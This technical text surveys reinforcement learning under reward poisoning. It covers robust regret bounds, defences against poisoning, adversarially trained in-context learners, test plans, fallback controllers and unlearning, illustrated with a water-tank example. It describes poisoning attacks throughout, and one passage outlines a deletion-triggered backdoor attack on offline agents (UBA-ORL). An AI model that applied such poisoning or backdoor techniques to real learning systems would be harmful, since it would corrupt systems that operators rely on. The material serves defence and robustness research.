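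A problem with only one state shows how an algorithm can use C. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the attacker can change them by at most C in total. After the agent has tried an action N times, chance typically makes the average wrong by up to about √(log T / N), and the attacker can add an error of at most C/N. The agent therefore widens its margin of uncertainty to

√(log T / N) + C/N

It stops trying an action only when even the top of that action's margin lies below the bottom of another's. If an action is worse than the best by Δ, ruling it out takes about log T/Δ² + C/Δ tries. Each try loses Δ, so the regret from that action is about

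log T/Δ + C

The corruption adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. With T = 10,000 and Δ = 0.1, the first term is about 92. A corruption of 50 makes the agent try the inferior action about 500 more times, which adds 50 to the regret.

With many states, such a bound was harder to prove. In Lykouris and colleagues' result, C multiplies the usual √T term. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* obtained a bound in which the two terms add, but its exploration step is computationally inefficient. Wei, Dann and Zimmert then proved, in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021), that an agent can achieve a regret of order

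min(1/Δ, √T) + C

apart from logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the problem. Here Δ is the gap between the best policy and the second best. The agent does not need to know C in advance.

If an agent guesses C too low, false rewards may make it permanently discard the best action, and if it guesses too high, it wastes time on inferior actions. Wei and colleagues run several copies of the learner with different guesses and give each copy a fixed share of the episodes, chosen at random. They divide each copy's total reward by its share to estimate what it would have earned by running in every episode. If one copy's estimate falls short of another's by more than its own guess allows, plus a margin for chance, they judge its guess too low. A copy with a high enough guess passes this test with high probability.

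These guarantees assume that the attacker fixes the false environment for an episode before the agent chooses its policy. C counts the falsification whether or not the agent encounters it. A man-in-the-middle attacker has an advantage over this model because it sees each action before altering the reward. The attacker studied by Rakhsha and colleagues sends few false messages, because the agent soon stops departing from the target policy. But C counts the false environment in every episode, so it grows in proportion to T and the bound permits a large loss. An assessor should therefore not use the number of false messages sent in place of C.

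Even under the theory's own assumptions, an attacker who corrupts a constant 1% of episodes makes C equal to 0.01T, so the average loss per episode may never shrink to zero. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) note in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* that papers on these algorithms usually provide neither practical implementations nor experiments.

### When no learner can do well

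All these guarantees hold only if the corruption is limited. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied the case with no limit in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In their model, each state has a true reward and an observed reward, and the two may differ, for example because a sensor is faulty. If the corruption can take any form, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

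The tank example shows where the factor of one half comes from. Suppose the agent receives the usual rewards. These may be the true rewards, or each true reward may be −5 minus the number received, and the agent receives the same data in both cases. In the second case, the true reward for overflowing is 0, and the best policy is to let the tank overflow forever.

Let r be a policy's average received reward. If the rewards are true, the policy loses −0.5 − r per step compared with the best policy. If they are reversed, its real average is −5 − r, and it loses 5 + r. The two losses add up to 4.5, so one of them is at least 2.25, half of the 4.5 that the worst policy loses. More experience does not help, because the agent cannot use it to tell the two cases apart.

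Everitt and colleagues found two ways around this result. The first is to give the agent evidence about a state's reward from outside that state. For example, the agent might infer the reward from a person's behaviour, or a supervisor might evaluate the state from elsewhere. With such data, the agent sometimes overcomes systematic sensor errors completely.

A majority vote among 2q + 1 sources reporting on the same state gives the true answer if at most q of them are false. For the tank, a vote among an overflow gauge, a flow meter on the drain and an inspector could tolerate one false source. But if all three reports cross the same unprotected link, a single attacker can falsify all of them.

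The second way is to choose less aggressively. Suppose 100 states have rewards between 0 and 1. Ten are worth at least 0.9, and an eleventh is worth 0, but a faulty sensor reports it as 1. An agent that goes to the state with the highest reported reward may always choose the eleventh and earn 0. An agent that chooses at random among the eleven states with reported rewards of at least 0.9 earns at least 0.9 × 10/11, or about 0.82, on average. This protects the agent only partly, and only if false high rewards are rare compared with genuine ones.

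### Defences that use knowledge of the attack

A defender who knows how the attacker works can narrow down what the true rewards might be. Banihashem and colleagues use this idea in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their attacker works like Rakhsha and colleagues', making the smallest changes that give the target policy its margin m. The defender considers every set of true rewards R that this attack would turn into the rewards it received, and chooses the policy π with the best worst case:

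max over π of min over R of score(π, R)

Suppose options A and B have true values of 0.8 and 0.5, rewards cannot exceed 1, and the attacker wants B to lead by 0.1. The smallest change, measured by the sum of squares, lowers A to 0.6 and raises B to 0.7. An undefended agent chooses B and earns 0.5. A defender who knows the margin sees that B leads by exactly 0.1, as it would after an attack, so the true values could be 0.6 + x and 0.7 − x for any x from 0 to 0.4. Choosing each option half the time earns 0.65 whatever x is, and no other rule guarantees as much.

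The defence reduces the loss from 0.3 to 0.15 in this example. Banihashem and colleagues also found cases where it nearly halved the loss, according to *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023).

The defence depends on knowing the margin. If the defender assumes 0.05, a lead of 0.1 looks too large to come from an attack, so the defender believes the false rewards and chooses B. Nika and colleagues therefore have the defender learn the margin over T rounds. In each round, the attacker chooses a margin and falsifies a new set of rewards. The defender chooses an estimate of the margin, computes a policy, and then learns the policy's true score. The attacker knows how the defender chooses and also learns from each round.

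The defender uses Exp3, a bandit algorithm designed for rewards that an opponent may control. With D possible margins, its regret compared with the best fixed choice of margin is of order

√(T D ln D)

For 10,000 rounds and 20 margins, this is about 770, or 0.08 per round, up to a constant factor. Nika and colleagues prove that if the true rewards can change arbitrarily, a defender cannot improve on √T growth, even by seeing the true rewards and the attacker's strategy after each round. If the true rewards come from a fixed distribution, the same information allows much slower growth, down to log T when the attacker's margin never changes.

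The defence was tested in a simulated environment with nine states and two actions, where the best policy scored 0.45 and the target policy −0.26. With the right margin, the defender recovered a nearly optimal policy in almost all cases, but overestimating the margin reduced its score. Over 10,000 rounds, regret grew steadily for an agent without a defence and for one that always assumed a margin of 0.5. The agent that learned the margin did far better. An agent that ignored the false rewards and learned only from past scores improved very late, because it had to choose among 512 policies instead of 20 margins.

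This defence has limited use on a live link because the defender computes its policy from a complete table of false rewards received in every round, instead of learning message by message. It also needs a trustworthy score after each round, such as a daily measurement of how much water overflowed. Nika and colleagues prove that a defender that does not know the attack model can suffer regret proportional to T when the attacker switches between models.

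### Training a learner against attackers

Sasnauskas and colleagues trained a neural network to learn from partly false rewards instead of designing a robust rule by hand. The network is a transformer, the type behind current language models, and it predicts the best action from a record of past states, actions and rewards. Its parameters stay fixed while it operates, but it is still an online learner because its behaviour changes as the record grows.

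The researchers first trained the network on many tasks with known best actions. They then gave each of 200 tasks its own attacker, which learned to reduce the network's true reward. Meanwhile, the network learned to predict the best action from the falsified record. In the main test, the agent chose 500 times among five options whose average rewards lay between 0 and 1. The attacker falsified 40% of the rewards by adding a fixed amount for each option. Subtracting 3 from an option's falsified rewards, about the most the budget allowed, lowered its average observed reward by 1.2. The table gives the regret, measured in true rewards, which would be about 167 if the agent chose at random.

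| Learner | Attack trained against this learner | Random falsification | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with adversarial training | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| Network without adversarial training | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 92.5 | 33.9 | 10.2 |
| UCB | 88.1 | 38.1 | 16.0 |
| UCB with a trimmed mean | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

Thompson sampling chooses each option with the probability that it is the best, given the record so far. Neither it nor UCB gained much from its robust version, and a rough calculation suggests why. If 40% of an option's rewards are false and lower than all the true ones, the median of the whole record is only the 17th percentile of the true rewards. With the random variation in this test's rewards, that is 0.29 below the true average. The best of the five options leads the second best by only 0.17 on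 average, so even comparing medians can fail to identify it.

The trained network has an advantage because it has learned what genuine rewards look like in these tasks and can discount implausible ones. It may lose this advantage if real tasks differ from those used in training. The network also did worse under random falsification than under the attacks trained against it, so those attacks were not the worst case.

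A second test used attackers that adapted to the agent's past behaviour. Against them, the regret of a network trained only on fixed falsifications rose to 88.1, about the same as that of Thompson sampling. Training against adaptive attackers reduced it to 37.1. An assessment of such a network should therefore consider which attackers were used in its training.

In a third test, on a 5 × 5 grid with one goal worth 1 a step and another worth 2, ordinary Q-learning earned almost as much under an attack trained against it (224.7 per episode) as it did without one (225.6). The attacker could change the reward on 40% of steps, by at most 1 each time. It could therefore lower the average reward at the better goal from 2 to 1.6 at most, and raise the other from 1 to 1.4. The better goal still had the higher average, so an agent that averages enough rewards can find it. This result is not evidence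 that Q-learning resists stronger attacks.

The adversarially trained network earned a reward of 242.2 under an attack trained against it and needed no practice in the new grid, whereas Q-learning first had 100 episodes of practice. But someone must supply the best action for each task used to train the network. When the researchers replaced 30% of those actions with the second-best option in the five-option test, regret under attack rose from 24.2 to 41.2.

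### Continuous control under false data injection

Vu and Doan (2026), in *Fixed-Time Resilient Integral Reinforcement Learning for Input-Constrained Unknown Nonlinear Systems*, present a method for equipment that moves continuously, such as a robot arm. Their attacker adds false data to the commands, while the agent's measurements remain true. The agent therefore learns from movements that its own commands only partly caused. The equipment follows

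ẋ = f(x) + g(x)(u + a) + d

where x is the state, u the agent's command, a the false data and d an outside disturbance. The agent does not know f, which describes how the equipment moves by itself, but it must know g, the effect of a command.

The agent plans against an imaginary opponent who controls a and d. Leaving out some weights, the agent minimises and the opponent maximises

∫ ( cost of deviation + cost of control − γₐ²|a|² − γ_d²|d|² ) dt

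The subtracted terms penalise the opponent for strong interference, which keeps the problem finite. The agent estimates the total future cost from a state as a weighted sum of fixed functions of that state. Over a short interval, this estimate should fall by the cost incurred. Any mismatch serves as the temporal-difference error, and the agent can calculate it without knowing f. The agent also reuses stored intervals, so it can keep learning once the equipment has nearly stopped moving.

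The update corrects the weights using two powers of the error, one above 1 and one below 1. The higher power corrects large errors quickly, while the lower one prevents small errors from lingering. The proof combines the learning error and the deviation of the equipment into a single quantity V that satisfies

V̇ ≤ −c₁V^ρ − c₂V^θ + Δ, with ρ < 1 < θ

The simulation's settings give ρ = 0.85 and θ = 1.5. Suppose c₁ and c₂ are both 1 per second and Δ is zero. V then falls from any starting value to 1 within 1/(θ − 1) = 2 seconds, and from 1 to zero within another 1/(1 − ρ) = 6.7 seconds. This is the "fixed-time" property, a time limit that does not depend on the starting point. Attacks, disturbances and approximation errors make Δ positive, so V is guaranteed only to enter a neighbourhood of zero, which grows as the interference gets stronger.

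The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The state stays within a region chosen in advance. The method does not ensure this.
- The false data and the disturbance have limited strength and finite total energy.
- The stored intervals contain enough variation to determine all the weights.
- The false data enter after the controller has limited its own command, so the motor can receive more than that limit. If the motor itself limits the combined signal, the method would generally need to be reformulated.

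Vu and Doan simulated a two-jointed arm. The controller could apply a torque of up to 8 at each joint, and from second 4 to second 10 the attacker added a torque of at most 0.95 at one joint and 0.75 at the other. The arm moved quickly to its target, and the learning error stayed small during the attack. From five starting positions, the arm took 1.30 to 4.16 seconds to come close to the target. In four of the five cases it did so before the attack began, so those times mainly measure recovery from the starting position.

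The initial weights mattered much more. The arm took 2.58 seconds with weights derived from earlier data and 57.84 seconds with the worst of the deliberately bad weights. The simulations did not include a controller without the resilient design, so they do not show how much that design contributed. The attack was also mild, at no more than 12% of the torque limit.

### The cost when there is no attack

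Robust methods usually reduce performance when all the feedback is true, and they tend to reduce it more when they are designed for stronger attacks. In Sasnauskas and colleagues' test with adaptive attackers, regret without an attack was 9.1 for Thompson sampling, 13.8 for the network trained against fixed falsifications and 21.3 for the network trained against adaptive attackers. On the grid, adversarial training reduced the network's reward without an attack from 306.8 to 267.4, or about 13%.

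An agent that widens its margins to allow for a corruption of C also incurs extra regret when no attacker appears. In the one-state example, allowing for a corruption of 50 adds about 50 to the regret. The method of Wei and colleagues largely avoids this loss because it does not commit to one estimate of C, but it has to run several learners.

Robust estimates can also hide real dangers. Suppose waiting in H usually does no harm but causes a flood one time in ten, with a reward of −50. The mean is −5, but the median is 0, so an agent that uses medians would let the tank flood. A trimmed mean that drops the top and bottom tenth also gives 0. No estimate can avoid this problem completely, because an attacker who can falsify a tenth of the rewards for waiting in H can make a dangerous tank's record identical to a safe one's, or the reverse.

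Trimming only the highest rewards would keep rare disasters, such as floods, in the record, but false penalties could still mislead the agent. Robust estimates are therefore best used only for decisions where a rare bad outcome is tolerable.

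## Testing the agent, responding to an attack and repairing what was learned

Each of the defences described so far fails against some attack. An operator therefore needs to test the whole agent under attack, decide in advance how to respond to an alarm, and have a way to undo what the agent learns from false feedback. The operator should run the tests in a simulator, where an overflow does no damage and the operator can see the true rewards.

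### A test plan

The plan applies four kinds of interference to each of the three signals. The table gives a harmful case of each for the tank.

| Interference | Level readings | Rewards | Commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | The first reading after the tank rises to H | Every overflow penalty | "Drain", sent at H |
| Delay | Every reading, by one step | An overflow penalty, until the agent drains | "Drain", until the tank has overflowed |
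| Replay | An old "N" while the tank is at H | An old 0 in place of an overflow penalty | An old "wait" in place of "drain" at H |
| Falsification | "N" whenever the tank is at H | −0.5 in place of −5 | "Wait" in place of "drain" at H |

The tester runs each of the 12 combinations first at random moments and then at the worst moments, both while the agent is learning the task and afterward. That makes 48 tests. The tester also needs runs without an attack, because some controllers fail on their own.

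In a larger system, the tester has to search for the worst moments to block, and no single search method is reliable. Haroon and colleagues compared their learned adversary with regular bursts of blocking and a simple rule that blocks whenever a model predicts that the system is about to move away from rest. The rule failed to crash the drone's conventional controller in 42% of runs, while the learned adversary always succeeded. But against two of the drone's learned controllers, regular bursts needed a little over half as much blocking as the learned adversary did. A tester should try all three methods and report the most harmful result.

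To separate the harm from wrong commands and the harm from wrong learning, the tester can run a second copy of the agent with learning switched off, from the same starting point and under the same attack. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) measures how long a misleading patch in a robot's camera view affects the robot after the patch is gone. It explains that an ordinary simulator snapshot is not enough to compare runs from the same starting point, because the robot's next moves also depend on the controller's history and the timing of its observations. The study therefore saves these too, and uses a snapshot only if a rerun from it reproduces the original run. For an agent that learns over a network, the snapshot should also include the Q-table or neural network, the visit counts, the stored experience and any messages still in transit.

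### What to record

The tester compares each attacked run with a run from the same snapshot without the attack, and records:

- the reward lost while the attack lasts;
- the reward lost after it ends;
- the number of steps from the end of the attack until the agent again earns as much as in the other run, and keeps doing so;
- how often the equipment crosses a safety limit, and how close it comes otherwise;
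- the time from the first blocked or false message to the alarm, and the number of learning updates in between;
- false alarms per hour in the runs without an attack.

The test must use the simulator's true rewards, because the agent's own log can look normal while the tank overflows. Any averaging window used to judge recovery should be much shorter than the recovery itself.

A single score for recovery can be misleading. Garcés, Rojas and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested controllers tuned by reinforcement learning under outages, noise and slowly growing sensor errors. Their index of "adaptive capacity" is

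1 − (error after recovery / error before the attack)

with negative values set to 0. They interpret 0 as a failure to recover. But a controller that returns exactly to its earlier error also scores 0, the same as one whose error stays ten times as large. A positive score means that the error is smaller than before the attack, which could happen if the controller was still settling when the attack began. Reporting the two errors separately avoids the problem. Their second measure, the remaining distance to a safety limit as a share of the permitted range, is more useful, provided the tester reports its lowest value during the run.

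### Average and worst-case results

An agent's average score over several attacks can hide one that it cannot withstand. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) show this with a learning agent that defends a simulated network of 13 computers, where the best possible score is 0. One attacker heads directly for the critical server, while the other tries to take over the whole network on the way.

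| Attacker in training | Score against the direct attacker | Score against the roaming attacker | Score against a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Roaming | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

Training with both attackers appears to do almost no better against the mixture than training with the direct attacker alone, and the difference of 1.2 is well within the margin of error. However, training with both improves the worst case from −104.1 to −79.2.

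The order of moves in the simulator also affected the defender's score. A defender trained to move before the attacker scored −17.2 in that order but −72.7 when the attacker moved first. Reversing the order for a defender trained to move after the attacker lowered its score only from −15.8 to −21.0. An attacker on a network link can change when messages arrive, so a test should vary the order of events within a step.

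These experiments accompany a review by McFadden and colleagues of 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply deep reinforcement learning to security tasks. The review checked for 11 common errors and found an average of 5.8 per paper, with at least two in each. About 71% of the papers did not fully show that training had settled, 67% did not adequately examine variation between runs, 55% did not fully deal with changing conditions, and 41% used environments that were at least partly oversimplified. The review excludes research on attacks against learning agents, so these percentages do not describe that field, but the errors matter there too. For example, if an agent's training has not settled before the attack, a tester may mistake its normal fluctuations for damage from the attack.

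An easy test, such as dropping messages at random, can also fail to distinguish a good agent from a weaker one. In another case study, two agents searched web applications for security flaws. Both found about 89% of the flaws in applications that did not filter their input. In applications that did filter it, one agent found 41% and the other 30%.

When the outcome varies from run to run, a tester can report the average loss in the worst 5% of runs, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends for safety-critical tasks. Suppose an agent loses 10 in each of 95 runs and 1,000 in each of another five. Its average loss is 59.5, about the same as for an agent that loses 60 every time, but its average loss in the worst 5% of runs is 1,000 instead of 60.

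Random testing may miss rare failures. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, point out that being confident that the failure rate is below ε requires at least 1/ε random runs. In their tests of simulated humanoid robots that had learned to stand, random testing needed a median of 110,000 runs to find one fall, while a targeted search needed 33. The targeted search used data from earlier versions of each robot's policy, which fell more often, to predict which starting positions were dangerous.

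The search works only if the final policy and its predecessors fail in similar ways. An online learner also keeps changing after the test, so a good result applies only to the version tested. The operator has to repeat the most important tests on later versions.

### How many runs are enough

Two runs of the same learner can end very differently, because exploration and the starting weights of a neural network are random. Let σ be the standard deviation of the result between independent runs, and Δ the difference the tester wants to detect between two versions of the agent. For an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false positive, the standard formula gives about

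n = 16 (σ/Δ)²

runs of each version. If the reward lost after an attack has a standard deviation of 100, confirming that a defence saves 50 takes 64 runs with it and 64 without. Halving the difference quadruples the number. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives figures for training language models, where a gain of 5 percentage points takes 16 runs and a gain of 2 takes about a hundred. It warns against using the variation between successive checkpoints of one run for σ, because that measures something else.

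Published experiments often use five runs or fewer. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two algorithms on a simulated running robot with five runs each, and got a significant difference from a standard test (p = 0.031) even though the algorithms performed equally well. The risk of such a false positive grows with the number of comparisons. If a defence has no effect, 48 tests at the 5% level will produce an average of 2.4 false positives. Dividing the level by the number of tests, to about 0.1% each, keeps the overall risk below 5%.

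In *CRAX* (2026), a set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning, the 95% margin of error was about 90% of the average score with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. On the hardest tasks, the margin was still about 30% with 20 runs because the agent sometimes failed to learn anything useful. McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five runs, and preferably 20 or 50. When two versions are compared, giving both the same random numbers can make the difference between them vary less.

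A test result of zero failures also needs a margin of error. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), an outcome that never occurred in 50 runs had a 95% interval with an upper limit of 7.1%. By the same formula, lowering that limit to 1% would take about 380 runs without a failure.

### Choosing a response to an alarm

The best response depends on which signals the operator can still trust and how often the alarm is false.

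| Response | What must still be trustworthy | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop learning but keep acting | Observations and commands | The agent learns nothing for a while |
| Switch to a local controller | A sensor wired to the equipment, or a rule that needs none | Usually poorer control |
| Shut down | A safe resting position | Lost production |

An agent doesn't need rewards to act, so stopping the updates is a good response when only the rewards are suspect. Stopping them does little harm, so a sensitive alarm can trigger this response even if it often gives false positives. The agent should also stop exploring, since exploration would worsen its performance without teaching it anything. The drawback is that an agent that has stopped learning cannot adapt, for example by moving away from a jammed channel.

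Freezing learning can also come too late. After 22 blocked penalties, a trained agent that records each one as zero prefers to wait at the high level (H), so a later alarm would freeze the wrong policy. The agent should therefore switch to a saved policy when it stops learning.

If observations or commands are suspect, a local controller is safer. For the tank, a float switch that opens the valve at H would match the agent's average of −0.5 a step without using the network. A local rule without a sensor could only drain all the time, which would average −1 a step. The float switch helps against a spoofed level sensor only if it measures the level independently.

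Shutting down makes sense when no trustworthy sensor remains and the equipment has a safe resting position. It requires stronger evidence than the other two responses because a jammer could trigger a shutdown to halt production. An operator can combine all three by freezing the agent at the first sign of trouble, switching to the local controller if the evidence grows, and shutting down only if the local controller can't keep the equipment within its limits.

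### A fallback that starts by itself

A stop command can't get through a blocked link, so the fallback has to be located at the equipment and start without a command. A timer there can restart whenever a new, authenticated command arrives and hand control to the fallback when it runs out. If the agent detects false data, it stops sending commands and lets the timer run out. An attacker who blocks the link can then trigger the fallback but can't prevent it from starting.

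Haroon and colleagues tested three learned controllers on each plant. These had a backup controller, which took over when a prediction showed the system leaving its safe region. In their model, the backup's commands had to pass through the same channel as all the others, so blocking the channel stopped them too.

The timer has to run out before the equipment can reach an unsafe state. The minimum-outage bound for the simulated pendulum is nine intervals of 0.05 seconds. If the fallback needs two intervals to take effect, the timer can allow at most six, or 0.3 seconds. Ordinary packet loss will also sometimes trigger the fallback. If the link loses 2% of commands at random, six in a row go missing about once in 25 years, but at a loss rate of 20% this happens about every 16 minutes.

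A jammer can keep the fallback running for long periods, so the fallback must perform acceptably throughout. When the link recovers, the agent should wait for a stretch of reliable communication before taking over again, or the jammer could make control switch back and forth. The agent must also exclude from its learning data any step on which the fallback was in control, unless it has a record of the fallback's action.

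### Recovery without repair

Suppose an attacker has blocked the tank's overflow penalties since learning began, and the agent has filled in zeros. It values waiting in H at 0 and draining there at −1. The penalties now start arriving again. With a step size of 0.1, each overflow changes the value Q of waiting to

Q + 0.1 × (−5 + 0.9Q − Q) = 0.99Q − 0.5

so the value falls to −0.5, then −0.995, then −1.485. After three overflows the agent drains. It later lets the tank overflow nine more times, because the value of draining also falls as the agent relearns, and waiting then looks better again for a moment.

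Recovery is much slower if the step size is one divided by the number of visits, a common choice that meets the classical condition for convergence. If the agent has already waited in H 1,000 times, it goes through about 220 overflows before it first drains. These reduce the reward by about 1,000 compared with the best policy, whereas three overflows reduce it by 13.5.

The small step size also protects a trained agent from attack. After 1,000 genuine waits in H, the agent would need about 8,500 blocked penalties, instead of 22, before it preferred to wait. An operator can keep this protection during normal operation and reset the visit counts after an attack. Resetting the count to ten brings recovery back to three overflows.

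### Returning to a saved policy

With a Q-table saved before the attack, the agent drains at once and the tank doesn't overflow. The copy must date from before the attack began, which may be long before the alarm. Suppose the operator saves the table 300 steps after an attacker starts blocking penalties, when the agent has made about 15 exploratory waits in H. By then the value of waiting has risen from −9.737 to −5.766. The agent still drains, so the copy would pass a test of its behaviour, but seven more blocked penalties would change its policy.

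The operator should therefore keep several copies of the agent of different ages, the oldest dating from before any attack that could still be undetected. Comparing their Q-values reveals drift that does not yet show in the agent's actions. The copies also need protection from the attacker. Restoring a copy also discards what the agent has correctly learned since it was made, such as the effect of a worn valve, so an older copy is safer but less up to date.

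### Removing false records

A replay memory is a buffer of past steps that an agent trains on. If the operator restores only the agent's policy, the agent can relearn the same error from false records in this memory after the attacker has left. In the tank, 22 updates from a false record that gives a reward of 0 for waiting in H are enough to make the restored agent prefer waiting, if the memory holds no true records of that action.

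The simplest remedy is to delete everything received since the operator could last trust the link. This also removes genuine records, but deleting only selected records can make the agent's estimates worse. Suppose the memory holds 100 true rewards of −5 for waiting in H, and an attacker has added 900 false rewards of 0 and 900 of −10. The average is still −5. If the operator removes the −10s because they lie outside the tank's range, but leaves the false 0s, the average rises to −0.5 and the agent learns to wait.

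*UBA-ORL* (2026) describes an attack that uses this principle against agents that learn from stored data. The attacker plants two groups of false records and later asks for one group to be deleted. The deletion activates a backdoor that makes the agent misbehave when it sees a certain trigger. An operator should therefore test the agent again after cleaning its records, and should not let outsiders decide which records to remove.

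Deleting a record also doesn't reverse the updates the agent has already made from it. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2026), in *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method that removes the record's influence on the agent. After the deletion, the learner must be exactly as likely to be in any given condition as if a neutral episode had taken the place of the deleted one from the start. They are mainly concerned with privacy but also mention poisoned data.

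The learner keeps running totals of visits, transitions and rewards, adds random noise to them, and computes its policies only from the noisy totals. When the operator deletes an episode, the program corrects the true totals and runs a randomized test of whether the noisy ones could plausibly have come from the corrected data. If they all pass, the program keeps every policy computed from them. If one fails, it adjusts that noisy total and retrains from that point.

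The chance of having to retrain is at most about ρ√(2 log₂ T) for T episodes, where the designer chooses ρ. With ρ = 0.01 and 10,000 episodes, this limit is about 5%. A smaller ρ makes retraining rarer but requires more noise, which adds a term proportional to 1/ρ to the bound on regret. The program must also store statistics for every episode, which takes 160 numbers per episode for a tank with ten-step episodes.

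The method can repair an agent after an attack only if the agent has a finite table of states and actions and the operator knows which episodes were false. An attack that lasted 20 episodes would require 20 deletions, which at 5% each would mean about one retraining on average. Retraining also assumes that later episodes can be run again with different actions. This isn't possible on real equipment, so the operator would need an accurate simulator or new experience.

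In some research, "unlearning" means making an agent perform worse in an environment it is supposed to forget. *Data Duplication* (2025) warns that this can also degrade the agent's performance in a similar environment. This method would be unsuitable for repairing an agent after an attack, because the repaired agent has to work well in the same plant.

### Restarting exploration

After a repair, the agent needs to explore again, starting with the actions it abandoned during the attack and those whose records the operator deleted. Without exploration, the tank agent with a step size of 0.1 never recovers from a false reward of −60 for waiting at the normal level (N). If it explores on one visit in ten, a rough calculation suggests that it prefers waiting again after about eight exploratory waits, or about 90 steps.

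Exploration needs true feedback, so it should begin only once the link is secure again or a separate sensor can confirm the results. The values of actions that the operator forbids, such as waiting in H, can come from records made before the attack.
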